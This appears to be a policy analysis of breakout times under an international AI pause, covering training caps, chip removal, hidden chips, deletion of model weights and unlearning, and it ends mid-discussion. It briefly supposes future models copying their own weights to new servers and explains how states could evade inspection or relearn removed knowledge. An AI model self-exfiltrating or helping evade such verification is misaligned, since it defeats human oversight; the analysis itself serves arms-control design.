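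### How long a training run takes

The time for a run is

time = F / (N × r × u)

where F is the FLOP required, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each chip and u the utilisation, meaning the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40 per cent utilisation it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴.

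Sixteen chips therefore deliver 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Dividing 10²² by that gives about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. The same calculation for larger clusters and larger runs gives:

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |
| 1.5 million | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 2 days | 10 days |

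The two larger clusters correspond to real data centres. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of that capacity, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The last column is the size of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, which was for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. That run was 500 times as large as the draft treaty would allow. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more compute, because the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly ten months on 100,000 chips and under three weeks on Colossus 2.

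Lee made a similar calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, December 2025). Lee estimated that the site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, or one every 31 hours on average. GPT-4's own run took 90 to 100 days. Lee's figure is for many runs happening at the same time. A single run using the whole site would lose some speed because more chips would have to exchange results, so the table's shortest times are probably too short.

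The times for 16 chips are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about arithmetic and utilisation. The drafters assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, and get 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. An agreement meant to last for decades has to allow for somebody waiting two years, or even five. Further training of existing models is a more immediate problem, because 16 chips would reach its limit of 10²³ FLOP in six months, or ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. Someone cheating outside the monitored sites could therefore break that limit long before they could train a forbidden model from scratch. Secretly linking ten such clusters, for about $5 million, would cut all these times by a factor of ten.

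For a party with large data centres, the level of a training cap has little effect on breakout time. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP. A party that has kept to a cap of 10²⁵ has done at most a tenth of the work, and the rest takes 26 days on 100,000 chips. Under a cap of 10²⁴, it has done at most a hundredth, and the rest takes just under 29 days. Making the cap ten times stricter therefore adds less than three days to breakout time, while halving the number of chips adds about a month. The stricter cap may still be worthwhile because it makes a developer less likely to create a dangerous model by accident. But negotiators who want a longer breakout time should focus on the number of chips.

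### What the calculation leaves out

The final training run is a small part of the work of developing an AI model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies' total spending on research compute with the cost of the final runs for their released models. These runs accounted for about 10 per cent of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The companies spent the rest on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data.

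Spending on compute roughly tracks the hours a company uses its chips, so these shares can be converted into time. Repeating all of that work on the same 100,000 chips would turn the 29-day run into a project of four to ten months. Most parties would not have to repeat it all, because they could do many of the experiments in small, permitted runs before breaking out, or copy what others had already found to work. A reasonable estimate is therefore one month for a party that has prepared thoroughly and ten months for one that has not. However, the shares come from a small sample of three companies, and the error bars on each share are wide.

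Chip failures and unstable training also delay long runs, because engineers have to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat the work since then. A team that has not done a large run for several years would probably lose more time this way.

Collecting training data takes time, but it does little to lengthen breakout. A party can gather and clean text on ordinary processors, where inspectors watching AI chips would not see it. It can also use an existing model to write training material, which requires AI chips but looks much like the ordinary use that the cap allows.

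After the main training run, called pre-training, developers train the model further in a stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the weights according to the results. Post-training can matter more than the size of the main run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A limit on total FLOP would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more dangerous model.

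Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. For the chips used by the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the assumed pre-training rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take 33 to 77 days, rather than 29.

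But a party that already has a strong model can skip pre-training. If it needed only 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to give that model a dangerous capability, the same chips would finish in about 6 to 23 days. The 10²⁵ figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows how much would be enough. Still, the example shows that the usual calculation, which starts from an untrained model, can overestimate breakout time as well as underestimate it.

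### Training limits and limits on running models

A cap on training does not restrict inference, which is running a trained model. If an existing model can help someone make a biological weapon, the breakout time for that capability is close to zero, however few FLOP the agreement allows for new training runs. The owner only has to remove any safeguards that stop the model from helping.

The November 2025 treaty's drafters knew of between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so the drafters thought it impractical to stop people from running them and limited only their further training. They were relying on none of these models being dangerous. They argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI research and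 find more efficient methods that make up for the missing compute. After that point, they write, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive.

Monitoring how people use models would be more invasive than monitoring training because inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but someone seeking help with a weapon might need only a few conversations, hidden among millions of harmless ones on the same chips.

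Automated AI research is easier to watch for, since it takes many copies of a model working for long periods. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to work logs, code and internal messages. The inspectors would audit the largest computing jobs and monitor how much compute each company used to run models internally. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop the agents from starting training runs on their own.

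Choussat and Khoja are probably right that inspecting how companies use their models for AI research requires no new technology, because the companies already keep most of the records. Inspections would also cover the activity that a training cap misses. But the limits last only as long as the inspectors are there, and a government that expelled them could resume using its models for AI research the same day.

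Another suggestion is to convert some data centres so that they can run models but not pre-train them, which could slow a reversal. The owner could undo a software restriction in hours, but if the conversion removed the fast connections between servers, the time needed to replace them would add to the breakout time. The converted data centres could still run a dangerous model that already existed.

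### Whom a cap protects

Governments could adopt a cap quickly. A ban on large training runs could take effect the day they signed it, and the draft estimates that inspectors could locate the biggest data centres within days or weeks. Moving the smaller clusters into declared facilities would take longer, and the draft allows 120 days for this. A government that later regretted the cap would have lost time and some progress but would still have its chips.

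A short reconstitution time protects the side that adopts the cap, but does little to reassure the other side. Suppose two rivals have equal numbers of chips, equally good methods and the same cap. Each would need the same time to train the forbidden model, so the responder's reconstitution time equals the cheat's breakout time. But the responder starts later, because it must first detect the breach and decide what to do. If detection takes two months and the decision takes one, the responder will finish three months behind, whether the training run lasts a month or a year.

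The time available to respond depends on how many chips each side has. A responder with ten times as many chips as the cheat could finish in 3 days a run that would take the cheat 29, so it would have 26 days to detect the breach and decide what to do. A responder with fewer chips would finish after the cheat even if it noticed the breach at once.

A responder that plans to stop the run rather than match it does not need to train anything, and the drafters rely on this. They acknowledge the worry that breakout would be too quick if the chips still existed, whereas rebuilding after the chips were gone might take a decade or more. But they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. They also want chips gathered in fewer places, partly because other governments could then disable them more easily.

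The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but 100,000 chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in seven hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still need about four more weeks. That might be long enough for a government that was ready to cut the power or bomb the site, but hardly for one that meant to try sanctions first.

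## Estimating how long it takes to rebuild after chips are removed

A party that keeps its chips under a cap can start a forbidden training run within days. If it has given the chips up, it must first recover or replace them, and how long that takes depends on how they were decommissioned. Chip decommissioning means any way of taking AI chips out of use, from turning off the power to demolishing the factories that could make replacements.

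The table lists six methods, roughly from most to least reversible. No state has yet decommissioned AI chips under an agreement, so most of the rebuilding times are rough estimates based on the work a party would have to do.

| Method | What a party must do to reverse it | Likely time | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Restore the power and restart the machines | Hours to days | At once if inspectors are on site; otherwise from heat and power use |
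| Sealing them under inspection | Break the seals and reinstall any chips in storage | Days if still in their racks; up to five months from storage | At once if there are cameras or resident inspectors |
| Locking them with a cryptographic licence | Obtain a valid key or defeat the lock | Minutes with a key; otherwise unknown | Perhaps not until the chips were running |
| Moving them to another country | Recover them, ship them back and reinstall them | Several months, if the host agrees | Yes, well before they were running |
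| Destroying them | Buy or make new chips and install them | Several months to two years | Probably, from orders, deliveries and building work |
| Destroying them along with the chip factories and lithography machines | Rebuild the machines and factories, then make the chips | Several years to more than a decade | Almost certainly |

### While the chips still exist

Switching chips off achieves little more than a cap does, because the building, cabling and cooling stay in place and the owner only has to restart the machines and replace any failed parts. Without inspectors on site, other governments would have to watch for heat. Large data centres have distinctive thermal signatures, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to a 2025 book that argues for halting work on superintelligence.

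A seal adds almost no delay, but a broken one shows inspectors straight away that something is wrong, which shortens the response time. Taking the chips out of their racks and storing them elsewhere adds more delay. In its construction timelines, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between when a data centre's roof is finished and when the data centre first operates, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. A party with stored chips and a building that still had power and cooling could probably restart faster, so five months is a cautious upper estimate.

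A cryptographic licence is a digital permit that a chip checks before it will run and that expires unless the holder of a secret key renews it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) mentions proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt the others' work by withholding its key. For the analysis, Finke assumes that no such system will be available.

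The time needed to reverse a licence is the hardest of the six to estimate. A state would hold the locked chips and could spend years trying to break the lock on a few of them. If it succeeded, or stole the key, it could unlock the rest very quickly, and outsiders might not notice until power use rose. A licence could therefore be easier to reverse than a seal. Negotiators should not count on a lock to cause any delay unless independent engineers have tried hard to break it.

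A country that moves its chips abroad can get them back only by agreement or by force, while the host could start using them within days. Relocation therefore lengthens the owner's breakout time but may shorten the host's. To avoid this, *Introducing Plan A* proposes moving nearly all chips, old and new, to licensed data centres where the other side's auditors can see what the chips are doing. It estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Some versions put each side's chips where its rival could easily destroy them, which matters mainly if the agreement collapses.

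Destroying chips is the first method that forces a party to find new ones, and inspectors can watch it happen. Inspectors would need to measure the computing power destroyed, not the number of chips, because a party could otherwise meet its quota by handing over its oldest hardware.

### Replacing chips and the buildings that hold them

The fastest known build of a large AI data centre took about four months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a reported 122 days for xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which the company had been told to expect would take two years. The data centre held 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in September 2024. The build was fast partly because xAI converted a disused factory instead of putting up a new building.

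Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that big American sites were taking 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power capacity. The one-year figure was xAI's plan for Colossus 2, but the site took 13 to 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. The first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by mid-October 2025, and the site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026. By then it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects it to have about 1.8 million in early 2027.

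Rich companies with willing suppliers achieved these times, and a state under sanctions would probably be slower. But a party that destroys its chips and keeps its data centres can skip most of the construction. If an agreement leaves the buildings standing, its drafters should assume that the owner could refill them as fast as it could get chips.

How fast removed chips could be replaced depends on how fast factories make new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. The total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). At that rate, about 6 million would have existed at the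 start of 2025, and factories would have made the other 14 million during that year.

At that rate, a year's production could replace 70 per cent of the world's AI chips. If the trend had continued through 2026, factories would have made another 46 million chips. They may have made fewer, because chip production had become the main constraint on new computing power by May, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS also notes that adding manufacturing capacity takes years.

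TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. That took about three and a half years, when TSMC could buy the machines it needed. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. Each weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and ASML sold 44 in 2024.

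If the EUV machines were also gone, rebuilding would take a party much longer. ASML spent 17 years and $9 billion developing the technology, according to a report quoted by Slow Boring, a politics newsletter. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that replicating the whole supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. That figure is reasonable for a country new to the industry, but engineers who had built the machines before and still had the drawings could presumably rebuild them faster. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype without ASML's help by the end of 2025, though a prototype is a long way from a factory full of reliable machines.

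### An example with half the chips destroyed

Suppose a party has 10 million H100-equivalents, half the world's total at the end of 2025, and the forbidden project would take six months on all of them. The project therefore needs 60 million chip-months, where a chip-month is one H100-equivalent running for a month. The party then destroys half its chips but keeps its data centres, while the world's factories keep producing chips at their 2025 rate. If the party can buy half of that output, it gets about 580,000 H100-equivalents a month, and each batch takes three months to install.

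It would need nearly nine months of deliveries to replace the 5 million chips, plus three months to install the last of them. Its reconstitution time is therefore just under a year. Its breakout time is shorter because the chips it kept can start work at once. If N is the number of chips it keeps and g the number it receives each month, the project finishes after t months, where

N·t + g·(t − 3)²/2 = 60 million.

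With 5 million chips left, t is nine and a half months. If the factories are closed, g is zero and the project takes 12 months. The same formula gives the results for deeper cuts:

| Share of chips destroyed | Breakout time, factories running | Breakout time, factories closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 months | 6 months |
| Half | 9.5 months | 12 months |
| 90 per cent | 15 months | 60 months |
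| All | 17 months | No progress until factories reopen |

Closing the factories adds two and a half months to breakout time if the party keeps half its chips, but nearly four years if it keeps a tenth. With the factories running, even a party that had destroyed every chip would need less than a year and a half to break out. Negotiators who want breakout times of several years therefore have to limit chip production as well as existing chips.

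The time needed also depends on what "closed" means. If the owner has locked the doors but kept the machines, it might restart production within months, and the result would be closer to the middle column than the right-hand one. If it has to build new factories, a party with no chips would need almost five years, assuming the factories take as long to build as TSMC's in Arizona and then match the old output. Losing the EUV machines could add many more years.

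The middle column assumes that the party would still receive chips after breaking the agreement. A country that depends on imports might lose its supply on the first day, while one with its own factories could seize their output. The United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, so its breakout time would depend on whether Taiwan kept supplying them after the breach.

Removing chips also lengthens the time a responder needs to rebuild, so an equally matched responder would still finish behind the cheater, as it would under a cap. But a long breakout time allows responses other than catching up, such as sanctions or an attack on the new factories. Other governments would have a good chance of noticing a chip factory in time, because it is a large building that takes years to finish.

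### The chips that nobody finds

The example also assumes that the inspectors know about every chip. The AI Futures Project estimates that 98.5 per cent could be located. *Introducing Plan A* describes the two main methods behind this estimate: finding the largest data centres, which are too big to hide, and using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace the rest.

Independent evidence suggests that most of this would be easy. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their governments could ask them where it was. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 Epoch had located an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites, using only satellite images, permits and other open sources. The gap between that and 98.5 per cent consists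 largely of smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find and together could use a lot of power.

The AI Futures Project also estimates how much compute a cheat could put to use. Its median is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's total, and it thinks an American one could probably do about the same, though it has studied that case less. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 0.5 per cent is 100,000 and 1.5 per cent is 300,000. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the modelling is still very uncertain.

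The remainder could be larger because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3.3 per cent of the world total, more than twice the share the AI Futures Project expects investigators to miss. Both estimates could be right if most smuggled chips are in ordinary commercial data centres that the Chinese government could find. But the United States would then be relying on that government's cooperation, and Nvidia's customer records would be little help because smugglers buy through intermediaries. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors sent to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, enough for about 450 chips at $30,000 each,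 which is a very small part of the estimated traffic.

Hidden chips are easiest to find when they are running. *If Anyone Builds It* considers an underground site like the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, an American military bunker with its own diesel generators. Such a site could probably power about 10,000 of the most advanced chips, but would need a tanker of fuel every day. A site with 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day, which other governments would notice.

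Chips in storage use no electricity and give off no heat. Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 imply that a rack of 72 newer Nvidia processors has the computing power of about 180 H100s, so the racks for 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover a little more than the area of a tennis court. A state could store them in an ordinary warehouse, where an inspector looking for electricity use would not find them, and move them to a prepared site when it was ready to break out.

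These hidden chips set a ceiling on breakout time. If a party has destroyed all its declared chips and cannot get new ones, it can still work with the hidden ones, and the time it needs is

ceiling = W / H

where W is the work the project requires and H the number of hidden chips. The next table applies this to the project of 60 million chip-months and to one a tenth as large:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Project of 60 million chip-months | Project of 6 million chip-months |
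|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 years | 5 years |
| 300,000 | 17 years | 20 months |
| 660,000 | 7.6 years | 9 months |

Destroying more declared chips cannot raise breakout time above these figures. A party with 300,000 hidden chips that had destroyed 99 per cent of its 10 million declared chips would need 12.5 years for the larger project. Destroying the last 1 per cent would add about four years. Finding 200,000 of the hidden chips as well would add another 33 years. Once most of the declared chips are gone, inspectors gain more from searching for hidden ones than from watching the last few data centres close.

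The figures for the larger project are consistent with the AI Futures Project's conclusion that a small covert project would need more than a decade. But they are based on methods staying the same. If better methods halved the required compute every year, and the hidden team had access to them, a project that would have taken 50 years would take about five.

The ceiling will also be lower if governments wait to act, because the same hidden share of a larger stock is more chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 0.5 per cent of them were hidden, those million chips would finish the smaller project in six months.

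Some of the remaining chips may be legal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It would combine supply-chain records with compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, power monitoring and short-notice inspections to find illegal clusters. Each of these methods could miss a well-prepared hoard, so anyone estimating breakout time should state how many hidden chips they assume, with a range.

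### Whether to dismantle the supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay posted on LessWrong, proposes an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the affected companies and offer generous prices for any chips still unaccounted for. The essay argues that the alternatives are worse. Governments may drift into mass surveillance to control dangerous AI if it gets steadily cheaper to build, or start bombing data centres if a disaster takes them by surprise.

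The essay's practical argument is that a handful of companies control the chip supply. TSMC is some years ahead of Samsung and Intel, and it depends on machines from ASML, which in turn depends on optics from the German company Zeiss. All are in countries friendly to the United States. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, adds that EUV machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. A remote switch could stop production very quickly, but an owner or a repair team might be able to turn the machine back on.

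Closing the factories would also stop a covert project from replacing its chips as they fail. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is disputed. If hidden chips lasted five years in continuous use, 100,000 of them could do 6 million chip-months of work. That would be just enough to complete the smaller project in the table, but not the larger one without better methods. Chips in storage would probably last longer, so this limit would not protect against a hoard of unused chips.

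Hidden chips would give their owner a bigger advantage in a world without other chips. A cluster of 100,000 is minor when legitimate developers have millions, but it could be the most powerful in the world after everyone else had scrapped theirs. A responder with no chips or factories could not catch up and would have to stop the project by pressure or force. Supporters of removal can reply that governments willing to demolish their own chip industry would also be willing to bomb a secret data centre. That is plausible for the governments that sign, but their successors ten years later may be less willing.

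Reversing a decade of progress in AI hardware would take more from consumers than the essay claims. It argues that they would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much lately. But AI services are themselves a large loss, and the draft treaty keeps monitored chips running so that people can go on using existing models. EUV machines are also used to make the processors in new phones and laptops. If Anyone Builds It would let factories continue making chips for other purposes, with monitors to ensure that none were specialised for AI. This would protect ordinary electronics, but preserving more civilian production also shortens the breakout time, because a party that expelled the monitors could return to AI chips far sooner than if it had to build a factory.

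The direct cost would be very large. Replacing the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $640 billion, based on the estimated $35.8 billion cost of Colossus 2, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including its buildings. Compensation for TSMC, ASML and their suppliers would add to that. Most investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking would also stop. That investment was 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The draft treaty is much less drastic, but it still acknowledges that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

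Those losses would be very uneven. Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose some of their most valuable companies. Countries without chip factories would have nothing to demolish, but they could no longer import AI chips and could not make their own if the agreement ended. The United States would give up its lead in AI.

China's leading developers still relied mainly on Nvidia chips when Blablová and Rahman wrote *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so closing TSMC would hurt them as well. But China also has factories outside that supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. SMIC uses an older kind of lithography because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China. An agreement that scrapped only EUV machines would take away the West's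 advantage and leave SMIC running. Scrapping the older machines too would fix this, but they also make the chips in cars and household appliances.

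## Judging whether a deleted model is really gone

A party that gives up its chips needs months or years to replace them, and other governments have a fair chance of noticing. A trained model is much easier to keep and hide. Its weights are files, and anyone with access to them can copy them perfectly for little more than the price of storage. An agreement may still require parties to delete models, as the LessWrong proposal for a pause does. The agreement's designers must then judge how much breakout time the deletion adds.

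### Why deletion is not like dismantling a warhead

When a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors can follow the plutonium or uranium into a guarded store. If the amounts don't match, they know some is missing. Copying a model's files leaves the originals unchanged, so inspectors have no such discrepancy to find. A developer can wipe every disk that inspectors know about and still be unable to prove that no other copies exist.

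Inspectors could at least check that the developer is deleting the right files. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to confirm that a model under test is the one the developer uses, by running it in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing chips would be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even a perfect check could only detect a decoy, and could not show that no other copies of the genuine files exist.

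Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats the difficulty of proving deletion as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers run multiple instances of a model on different chips and regularly save checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights partway through the run. Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, it may be impossible to convince them that every copy is gone, even if it is true. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run might not be enough, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

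The conclusion applies to any model that Barnett would call "catastrophically dangerous", which means one that could cause large-scale harm, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett also rates 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them. Cheating on chip monitoring is reversible, while losing track of existing chips is difficult to reverse. Training a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse, whether or not the developer releases it.

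Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted, and the argument favours halting early. But the argument depends on how computers store files, so readers can accept it even if they reject the institute's policy. It might be easier to show that a model had been deleted if it had been trained from the start on sealed machines under joint guard, but existing models were already on many machines before anyone asked for such precautions.

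### How far deletion moves the starting point

Deleting a model lengthens breakout time only if it forces a party to start from a weaker one. The party would start from the best model it can still get, which may be one the agreement lets it keep or one that somebody else has published or shared.

The most favourable case is a model held by one developer that has never released the weights. If the developer honestly deletes it, any later breakout has to start from the best public model, or from a better one if the agreement permits it. Even so, the deletion order may also have to cover cloud providers, because developers often run their models in those providers' data centres.

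If somebody has stolen the model, or the developer has shared it with an ally, those copies remain after the owner deletes its own. Deletion can even make matters worse, because the thief may then have the best model left. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a model from spreading if only a limited group had received it, but verifying that nobody in the group had passed it on would be extremely difficult. An analyst who suspects a theft should therefore assume that the thief still starts from the stolen model. Barnett also considers future models that could copy their own weights to new servers. To delete one of those, investigators would have to find machines whose owners might not know what they were running.

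A developer that has distilled a stronger model, by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, keeps its own model after the stronger model is deleted. It may also keep the answers, which look like any other text and could be used to train another model later. Its starting point is therefore the distilled model, which may be close to the original on tasks the answers covered and well behind on others. Deletion also cuts off new answers, so it can set back a developer that relies on them more than the change in starting point suggests.

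### The floor set by open-weight models

Because no agreement can recall weights that thousands of people may have downloaded, the best public model is a floor that deletion cannot lower.

In early December 2026 that floor was about three months behind the best closed models on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag of the best open-weight model grows by a day every day until somebody publishes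 a better one.

Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it was not significantly worse. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raised the average to six months. For cyber capabilities, which may matter more to a government than general ability, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

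All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared 17 tests and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 on the public ones. The leading companies also have better unreleased models, which public scores do not cover.

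Deleting every closed model would move the starting point back by three to ten months, plus whatever lead the unreleased models have. The LessWrong pause proposal assumes six to eight months. Using Raschka's three months instead shortens the rough breakout time from 18–32 months to 15–27 months.

But the lag measures months of progress at the industry's full speed. A party with a tenth of the chips would probably take much longer to make the same progress, so deletion is more useful when the agreement also limits chips.

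The floor rises whenever a developer publishes a better model. Governments could stop this by banning publication, and an earlier ban would be more useful because models already public would stay public. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### How quickly a party could restore a deleted model

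A party that has secretly kept a copy only has to load it onto enough chips. Reading a terabyte from a single drive takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. Moving weights within a data centre can be much faster. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) report transferring a trillion-parameter model of about two terabytes from the machines training it to 128 H100s in 7.53 seconds. If the chips and software are ready, restoring the model takes minutes or hours.

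Running a hidden copy also takes very few chips. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors. LMSYS's engineers also trained the model further on 64 of them, fewer than the 72 in a standard rack. A 12-hour run raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 43 to 77 per cent. A party with a hidden copy could therefore use a single rack to improve the model as well as run it.

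The November 2025 draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes, so it would not fit. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

A party that has deleted every copy of a model has to train it again to get it back. If the party kept its code, data and notes, the second attempt should be much cheaper, because it could skip most of the experiments behind the first. Repeating a training run the size of Grok 4's would still take about five months on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

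Better methods would shorten the new run. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If research continued at that pace for a year after the deletion, the five-month run would take between two days and seven weeks. That range is too wide to be useful for planning, and an agreement that restricted research should slow these improvements.

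Saved checkpoints would make a bigger difference to retraining time. A party that kept one from nine-tenths of the way through the original run could recreate the model in about two weeks instead of five months. A deletion order therefore has to cover checkpoints and any models derived from the original, as well as the final weights.

The times for the two situations can be set side by side, using 100,000 H100-equivalents for the training runs:

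| What the party still has | Work needed to restore the model | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A complete copy | Load it onto a few chips | Minutes to hours |
| A checkpoint from 90 per cent of the way through | Finish the training run | Two weeks |
| Code, data and notes, but no weights | Repeat the training run | Five months |

An honest party could thus need months to restore a deleted model that a cheat with a hidden copy could restore the same day. The honest party may also have no warning, because inspectors might not learn of the copy until the cheat started running it, and might not notice even then.

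Verifying a deletion matters more when the deleted model was more dangerous. Suppose the model was still 18 months of work away from the capability the agreement is meant to prevent, and honest deletion sets a party back another three months. A party that secretly kept a copy could then break out in 18 months instead of 21. The other side can plan for 18 months and loses little by being unable to verify the deletion. But if the model already had the forbidden capability, a party that kept a copy could break out within hours, and any response that takes weeks would come too late.

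Designers should therefore calculate breakout time as though the rival had kept a copy, and not count on any further delay. This also supports Barnett's view that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models rather than rely on deleting them later.

### Removing one ability instead of the whole model

Deleting a model also ends its legitimate uses, so a party might offer to remove only the dangerous knowledge. In this process, called unlearning, researchers adjust the weights until the model does badly on a chosen subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. But the owner still has the rest of the model and may be able to restore the removed knowledge.

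Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested how easily this could happen. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge. The original model answered 57.6 per cent correctly. A common unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal activity on the chosen subject towards a random pattern, reduced this to 28.7 per cent, not far above guessing. It also cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 65.1 to 52.8.

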